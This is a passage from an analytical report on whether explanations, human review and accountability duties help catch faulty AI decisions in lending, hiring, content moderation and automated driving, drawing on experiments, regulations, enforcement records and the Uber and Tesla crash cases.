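Sometimes the explanation itself reveals the fault. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan. One group decided alone, another had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had help from an AI that used both.

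The screen showed how the AI had weighed each characteristic. In one example, the AI gave a man two pluses for his gender and a woman two minuses for hers. The researchers had also warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants were still just as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. The fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias.

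Everyone who had AI help saw explanations, so the experiment cannot show what effect the explanations had. It does show that people may not act on a fault even when it is visible. Participants earned more when the applicants they chose performed well, so they had a reason to follow any system that seemed to predict performance. In later interviews, they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

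People also follow biased advice when nothing on the screen reveals the bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose job candidates from sets of equally qualified résumés. They chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates without AI, but when an AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some did so even when they thought the AI's recommendations were poor.

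A direct warning about bias may help somewhat. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to make parole decisions. When the AI's advice came with a chart of its supposed ethnic bias, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone. Adding the chart to the advice improved fairness only marginally, so most of the improvement may have come from the advice itself, which the researchers had balanced. The charts also showed random numbers rather than measurements of a real model, so the experiment tested how people respond to a warning, not whether they can detect bias.

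The features an explanation displays can also affect whether people follow the AI. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked people to predict occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. When the AI highlighted words linked to gender, people overrode more of its stereotyped recommendations. When it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job, they relied on it more, including when it made stereotyped mistakes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. "Debts too high" resembles the second kind, because debt is obviously relevant to a loan.

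Overriding the AI isn't always an improvement. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers a lender who reviews predictions that the model has flagged as uncertain. A biased lender could refuse members of a protected group whom the model leaned towards approving, leaving them worse off than if the model had decided alone.

### Feeling fairly treated and finding a fault

Research on people subject to a decision has mostly measured how fair the decision seems to them. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision in a loan scenario with 267 people. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the procedure seemed fairer when people could contest the decision. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out that human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness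 in that study.

A greater sense of fairness could make accountability less likely. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), citing research on procedural justice, reports that people tend to see a procedure as fairer when they have a legitimate way to contest the decision, and that this can influence whether they accept or contest it. A good appeals process might therefore persuade some people not to appeal. That does no harm if the decision was right, but an applicant wrongly refused a loan would go without it, and the bank would not have to answer for the mistake.

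A rise in appeals would show that explanations help people find faults only if people who received wrong decisions appealed more often than people who received correct ones. Fairness ratings cannot show this difference, because someone can be satisfied with a mistaken refusal or angry about a correct one. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that researchers should study the effect of explanations on perceived fairness together with people's ability to contest decisions.

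Unlike the officer, the applicant would recognise the paid debt if the bank showed it to her, but she might then find it hard to use that knowledge. *Fair and Responsible AI* also describes a study in which social media users who had challenged moderation decisions complained that they had no clear instructions for appealing, got no reply, or could not reach a human.

### Telling reviewers that they must answer

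A bank could also tell the officer that she will have to justify her decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this approach in 2000 with students doing simulated flight tasks. They counted how often students missed a problem because the automation had not flagged it, and how often they followed an automated instruction that more reliable information contradicted. Students who had to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors.

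Results with professionals were weaker. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Pilots already answer for their flights, so telling them they were accountable may have added little.

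Newer evidence is scarce. In a university thesis, Wilkins found surprisingly little research on how accountability works when people use automation. The closest recent test may be the maze experiment with higher pay, since it also gave people more to gain from being right. But a bonus is different from having to justify a decision to someone who can question it.

None of these experiments compares accountability directly with explanations, so they don't show which works better. The two seem to address different parts of the problem. In the cost-benefit terms of Vasconcelos and colleagues, an explanation can reduce the effort of checking, while accountability raises the benefit. The officer may need both. If she has to answer for her decisions but cannot see the proof of payment, she has no way to check them. Even with the proof on her screen, she may not look at it if the bank allows her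 40 seconds per file.

What the loan officer is held accountable for also matters. The student experiment rewarded care because it held participants accountable for accuracy. If the officer's manager asks only about loans that defaulted, she is safer rejecting an applicant with a low score than questioning the score.

### What laboratory results can tell standards bodies

In several large experiments, reviewers who were given explanations did not catch mistakes. These results refute any general assumption in a standard that explanations will lead reviewers to catch them. Laboratory experiments can also compare formats under equal conditions. Some of the better formats, such as flagging unusual cases or asking reviewers for their own estimate first, would be easy to write into a standard.

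It is much harder to predict from these experiments how many mistakes a bank's officers would catch. The AI in most of them was wrong between about one time in six and half the time, while a working credit model might make far fewer clear mistakes. If 20 of every 1,000 refusals it recommended were wrong, and officers behaved like the people who saw explanations for the LSAT questions, they would correct about 10 of the 20 wrong refusals but also overrule the model on about 106 of the 980 sound ones.

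No bank would tolerate that, and real officers would soon learn to trust the model more, so they might catch fewer of its mistakes. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes evidence of recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel", where experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was better.

The choice of participants may bias results in the opposite direction. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, and four that did not. Those four all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Many of the other nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and may have had little reason to look closely. The professionals who followed the discriminatory AI are an important counterexample,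 although their task was artificial too.

Most experiments also last a single session, while an officer may use the same system for years. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky judges, who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits. An explanation's effect on decisions could fade in the same way.

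A standard could address some of this uncertainty by requiring a test instead of a particular explanation format. The vendor or the bank would mix known mistakes into ordinary cases, give the cases to the people who will review the system's output, and report how many mistakes they corrected and how many sound decisions they overturned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* already recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong. For credit scoring, the planted mistakes would have to include false entries in the file, with the contrary evidence stored where an officer would normally have to look for it.

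## What followed where explanation and record duties were in force

Experiments can show whether a reviewer catches a planted mistake, but not whether a regulator or court then acts on it. Duties that have applied for some time can help show that. US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, and the largest online platforms in the EU have had to give reasons for removing content since August 2023. Two car crashes are also relevant because detailed computer records reached investigators or a jury.

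None of this evidence isolates the effect of a technical standard. The duties came from legislation and court procedure, and they took effect alongside powers such as the power to fine. There was also no comparable group of firms without the duties.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and amended it in 1976 to require lenders to tell refused applicants why they were refused. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the "principal reasons". *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that these must describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. The lender does not have to describe how each factor affected the result. The official sample reasons are general phrases such as "length of employment"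 and "limited credit experience". According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), a notice may list at most four reasons.

As written, this duty is stricter than the ISO/IEC draft on explainability, which accepts a reason that would merely have been sufficient for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) connects this strictness to the Act's purpose. If a lender could name any innocuous factor, the notice would not discourage the lender from refusing people because of their race or sex.

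However, Regulation B does not say how to extract a principal reason from a machine-learning model, and *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* warns that any formal method would make a vague legal term look more precise than it is. In the earlier example, changing the reference population changed the main reason for the refusal from debt to income. A US notice would probably have listed both, since it has room for four reasons and that model had only two inputs. With 20 inputs, the choice of method could determine which factors the notice leaves out.

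A separate US statute may help her more. If a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, it must identify the bureau that supplied the report. Under the U.S. Code (2022), it must also tell the applicant that she can get a free copy within 60 days and dispute anything inaccurate in it. She could then read the false entry. But the lender must state in the same notice that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it, so she would have to work out for herself that the entry had caused the refusal.

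There is little direct evidence on how many refused applicants do this. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* cites analysts who think that people can rarely act on the notices. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) supports them with an empirical study of consumer finance models, which found that standard methods for picking the most important features can highlight ones that applicants cannot change, or that would not alter the decision if changed. A notice listing such features could be accurate and still give an applicant nothing to act on.

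In Consumer Reports' *Credit Checkup* (2024), 44% of respondents who managed to check their credit reports found at least one error, and 27% found one in the information about their debts. Those who found errors had trouble getting them fixed. The survey did not sample refused applicants. People who already suspected a problem may also have been more likely to take part, so the true error rate could be lower.

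An applicant also cannot tell from the letter whether its reasons are true. In November 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that staff had rejected credit card applicants they believed were Armenian American and invented other reasons for the refusals. People made those decisions, not a model, but the case shows that a duty to give reasons does not by itself produce honest ones. Exposing the false reasons took a regulator with access to the bank's internal communications.

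The closest case involving AI comes from Massachusetts. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes an agreement with Earnest Operations over its AI underwriting models, which the state said risked harming non-white and non-citizen applicants. According to the National Law Review, the state also alleged that Earnest's denial notices didn't give the real reasons for refusals because of limitations in its system's design, and that staff could override the models without any written policy. The settlement requires Earnest to test its lending for unfairness every year, stop using certain variables and report to the Attorney General.

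Inaccurate reasons became one of the grounds for a legal claim, which is roughly what supporters of explanation duties hope for. But the settlement covered several allegations, and the payment cannot be divided among them. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office records that the state also relied on its general consumer protection law.

There is now less federal guidance on AI models. In 2022 the CFPB told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that they could not tick a reason on the agency's sample form if it did not identify the real one. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the agency withdrew 67 documents, gave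 as its general reason a policy of not issuing guidance, and did not question the content of any of them. The circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give accurate reasons.

Liput (2026) writes in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* that the CFPB issued a new circular on 5 May 2026 with much the same message. That report is unconfirmed. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, and the description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular.

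A better documented change limits what an applicant can do with an accurate explanation once she has it. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that, since 21 July 2026, the regulation no longer recognises disparate impact, which occurs when a policy that looks neutral falls harder on a protected group. Suppose the bank's letter had named the applicant's postcode, and postcodes in her city track race closely. Before the change, she could have cited Regulation B to argue that the effect was unlawful whatever the bank intended, but now she would need evidence of intent or a state law that still covers effects.

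### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates that it uses such a tool. The law does not entitle a rejected candidate to an explanation.

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects members of different groups. If the tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 35 divided by 50, or 0.70. As a rule of thumb, US regulators may look for discrimination when the ratio is below 0.80. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply.

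*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how many employers posted anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students each searched several employers' websites as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
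|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With none open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Fewer than one employer in 20 had posted an audit. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer may use no such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. The definition depends partly on how much weight recruiters give the score, so the law could cover one firm but not another that uses the same tool. Employers can also email notices to candidates, and the students would not have seen those. The researchers call this situation *null compliance*, in which an outsider who finds nothing cannot tell a breach from an exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

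Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits fell below 0.80, although people in the auditing industry had said in interviews for a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, miss that threshold. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. The researchers cannot prove that employers held back bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. Publishing a bad ratio could help a rejected candidate or a federal agency build a discrimination case, while the maximum penalty for posting nothing is $1,500 a day.

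That penalty matters only if somebody imposes it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the posting.

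The department had taken the 32 names from lists of companies with published audits, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Its review therefore made it no more likely to contact the hundreds of employers in the Cornell sample that had posted nothing. An employer unsure whether the law covered it would have drawn more attention by complying.

Complaints were supposed to fill this gap, but the department received very few, according to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and Timko and Schmidt report that an operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. One would also expect few complaints under a law that gives candidates little information on which to base a complaint. They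 cannot see their own scores, and most would not know that software had scored them.

*Null Compliance* attributes part of this to the law, which it interprets as giving the department no power to investigate without a complaint. The Comptroller disagreed, finding that the law permits proactive enforcement but that the department rarely tried it. The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The proposals it declined included studying why complaints were so rare and looking for unreported violations.

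Enforcement may now be getting tougher. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has a larger budget, a research and analytics division and an interest in algorithmic decisions. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Any penalties that follow would be evidence about the value of an active regulator at least as much as about that of posting audits.

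Other states have borrowed from the law without adding a requirement to give reasons for decisions. Connecticut's version, which takes effect in October 2027, requires employers to name the tool and disclose its purpose and data sources. Cunningham and Witt note that legislators removed a requirement in earlier drafts of the bill to state the core reasons for an adverse decision.

### Statements of reasons from online platforms

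Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell users why they have removed or restricted something. Every online platform except the smallest must also send these statements of reasons to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the database revolutionary compared with earlier reports, which gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

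*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) analysed 156 million statements from two months and found that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared 353 million statements from the first 100 days with the eight largest social media platforms' own transparency reports, and found that a considerable part of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X. *Automated Transparency* examined 131 million statements from November 2023 and found some gain in openness, but still judged compliance problematic because the form leaves platforms so much discretion over what to say.

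These studies show that a legal duty can make companies produce reasons on a huge scale, but they offer much less evidence about whether the reasons are right. The public entries leave out the removed posts, so a researcher can count how many a platform attributed to hate speech but cannot read them to check that judgment.

The user who wrote the post is better placed, since she knows what it said. Her statement must tell her how to object. She can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an independent body whose decisions do not bind the platform, or sue. At least one user has won in court. In July 2024, an Amsterdam court held that X had breached Article 17 by not properly telling Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, why it had restricted his account's visibility. The duty to explain gave him a claim in its own right. But few users would take a large company to court over a temporary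 restriction.

For everyone else, the complaint system matters more, and there the statement may not be enough. In October 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram did not let users add explanations or supporting evidence when they appealed. A user could then know why Meta had removed her post and have proof that the reason was mistaken, but have no way to submit it. Stewart calls this failure evidence without a forum, though here users had a forum but could not give it their evidence. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned other duties.

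More detailed statements might help slightly, because a user who knows which clause she supposedly broke can dispute something specific. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's broad categories with particular clauses in platforms' terms and conditions. But a clause picked afterwards by a separate model is a guess, and the platform may have relied on a different one.

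### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator behind the wheel, Rafaela Vasquez, was meant to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The car's records let the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, reconstruct the crash almost to the tenth of a second. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it discarded her previous path, so it could not predict where she was going. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected that a collision was coming, it waited one second before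 responding, a delay Uber had built in to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that the carmaker, Volvo, had installed.

A cabin camera showed Vasquez looking down for much of the trip, and data from the streaming service Hulu indicated that her phone had been playing a television show.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators, and lack of adequate measures against the inattention that automation tends to produce. The criminal process addressed far fewer of these failures. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of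 supervised probation.

Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash, so no civil jury considered the company's share of responsibility. A jury could not have read the NTSB's conclusions anyway, because federal law bars the board's reports from lawsuits for damages. The board's report was public and gave the most complete account of Uber's part in the death, but no forum with power over the company used it to impose a penalty.

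Vasquez's position closely matches what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, although she was also at fault, since an attentive operator would probably have stopped the car. The records could not ensure legal scrutiny of both parties.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A year later, on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle that Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing next to. The crash killed her and badly injured him.

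As in Tempe, a distracted person had failed to supervise an automated system, but this time the victims' side sued the manufacturer. Their lawyers wanted the detailed data that Autopilot had recorded before the crash, and Tesla said it could not find any. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent the data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. A specialist the plaintiffs had hired recovered the file from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. The company said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything.

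The recovered data showed the jury what the system had detected before impact. In August 2025 the jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. It is uncertain how much the data influenced the verdict, because jurors do not explain their decisions and these jurors also heard other evidence, including about how Tesla had marketed Autopilot.

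Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending, with its latest update dated 9 July 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, has urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would require carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry.

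Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the verdict. Failing that, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. The punitive award would then be about $128 million if the court counts only the $42.6 million in compensatory damages that Tesla owes. Tesla's liability could still shrink or disappear.

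### What made the difference in the two crashes

The quality of the records does not explain the difference between the two cases. If anything, Uber's were more revealing, because they exposed design choices the company had made months earlier. Each company held the data about its own system. In Tempe, public investigators had the authority to obtain it, and Uber cooperated. In Florida, private plaintiffs had to rely on the court's rules for exchanging evidence and, when those produced nothing, on having the physical computer and an expert who could read it. If McGee's car had burned, Tesla's statement that it had no data might have ended the matter.

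The legal rules differed even more. The criminal case in Arizona depended on whether Vasquez had behaved with enough disregard for others' safety, which could be judged from the cabin video with little help from the software's logs. Product liability law let the Florida jury consider whether Tesla's design and warnings were defective and divide responsibility by percentage, even though McGee's fault was as obvious as Vasquez's.

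The two cases differed in many other ways. Uber was testing an experimental car with its own paid operator, while Tesla had sold a finished product to a member of the public. One civil case settled before trial and the other did not. Two crashes are too few to tell which difference decided the outcome, but they show that cases with much the same kind of record can end in a conviction for the person at the controls or a large award against the manufacturer.

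For the refused loan, this means it matters who can use the log. If only the bank's managers can read it, they will most easily find the officer's signature and the 40 seconds she took. A court that could order the bank and the vendor to hand over their records and divide the fault between them would have reason to examine the cut-off and the bureau's delivery too.

### Whom explanations serve inside organisations

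Most explanations of AI systems never reach a court, a regulator or the person affected. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanation methods did so to help their own machine-learning engineers debug models, and they seldom passed the results on to the people affected by the models' decisions.

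Companies have good reasons to use explanations for debugging rather than send them to customers. An engineer can discard an explanation that turns out to be wrong, while a company has to stand by one it has sent to a customer. Debugging can also help customers, because faults fixed before release do not harm them. But it does not give anyone outside the company a way to question the company.

Newer studies suggest the practical problems remain, although none described here repeats the 2020 survey to see whether the audience has changed. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) interviewed practitioners who work with language systems and found that they disagreed on what explainability means and struggled to judge whether an explanation was good. Similarly, most of the data scientists in a study by Krishna and colleagues had seen explanation methods contradict each other.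 A firm with these problems could truthfully report that it provides explanations without knowing whether they are correct.

Even in finance, where lenders have for 50 years owed reasons to the people they refuse, researchers tend to study explanation as something that employees need for their work. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), for example, drew on 20 interviews from April to November 2025. The researchers asked people for which of their tasks explanations mattered most, and whether they mainly used a system's outputs, built or validated models, or oversaw projects, all of which are jobs inside a firm.

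*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that explaining a system is teamwork, and that it works only if an organisation allows time for it and has routines for discussing what the explanations reveal. It also proposes that a human intermediary convey explanations to the people affected. At the bank, the intermediary could read the refusal alongside the applicant's file, then phone her to ask whether the debt is still open. This would not require better post hoc methods, but the bank would have to pay for the intermediary's time.
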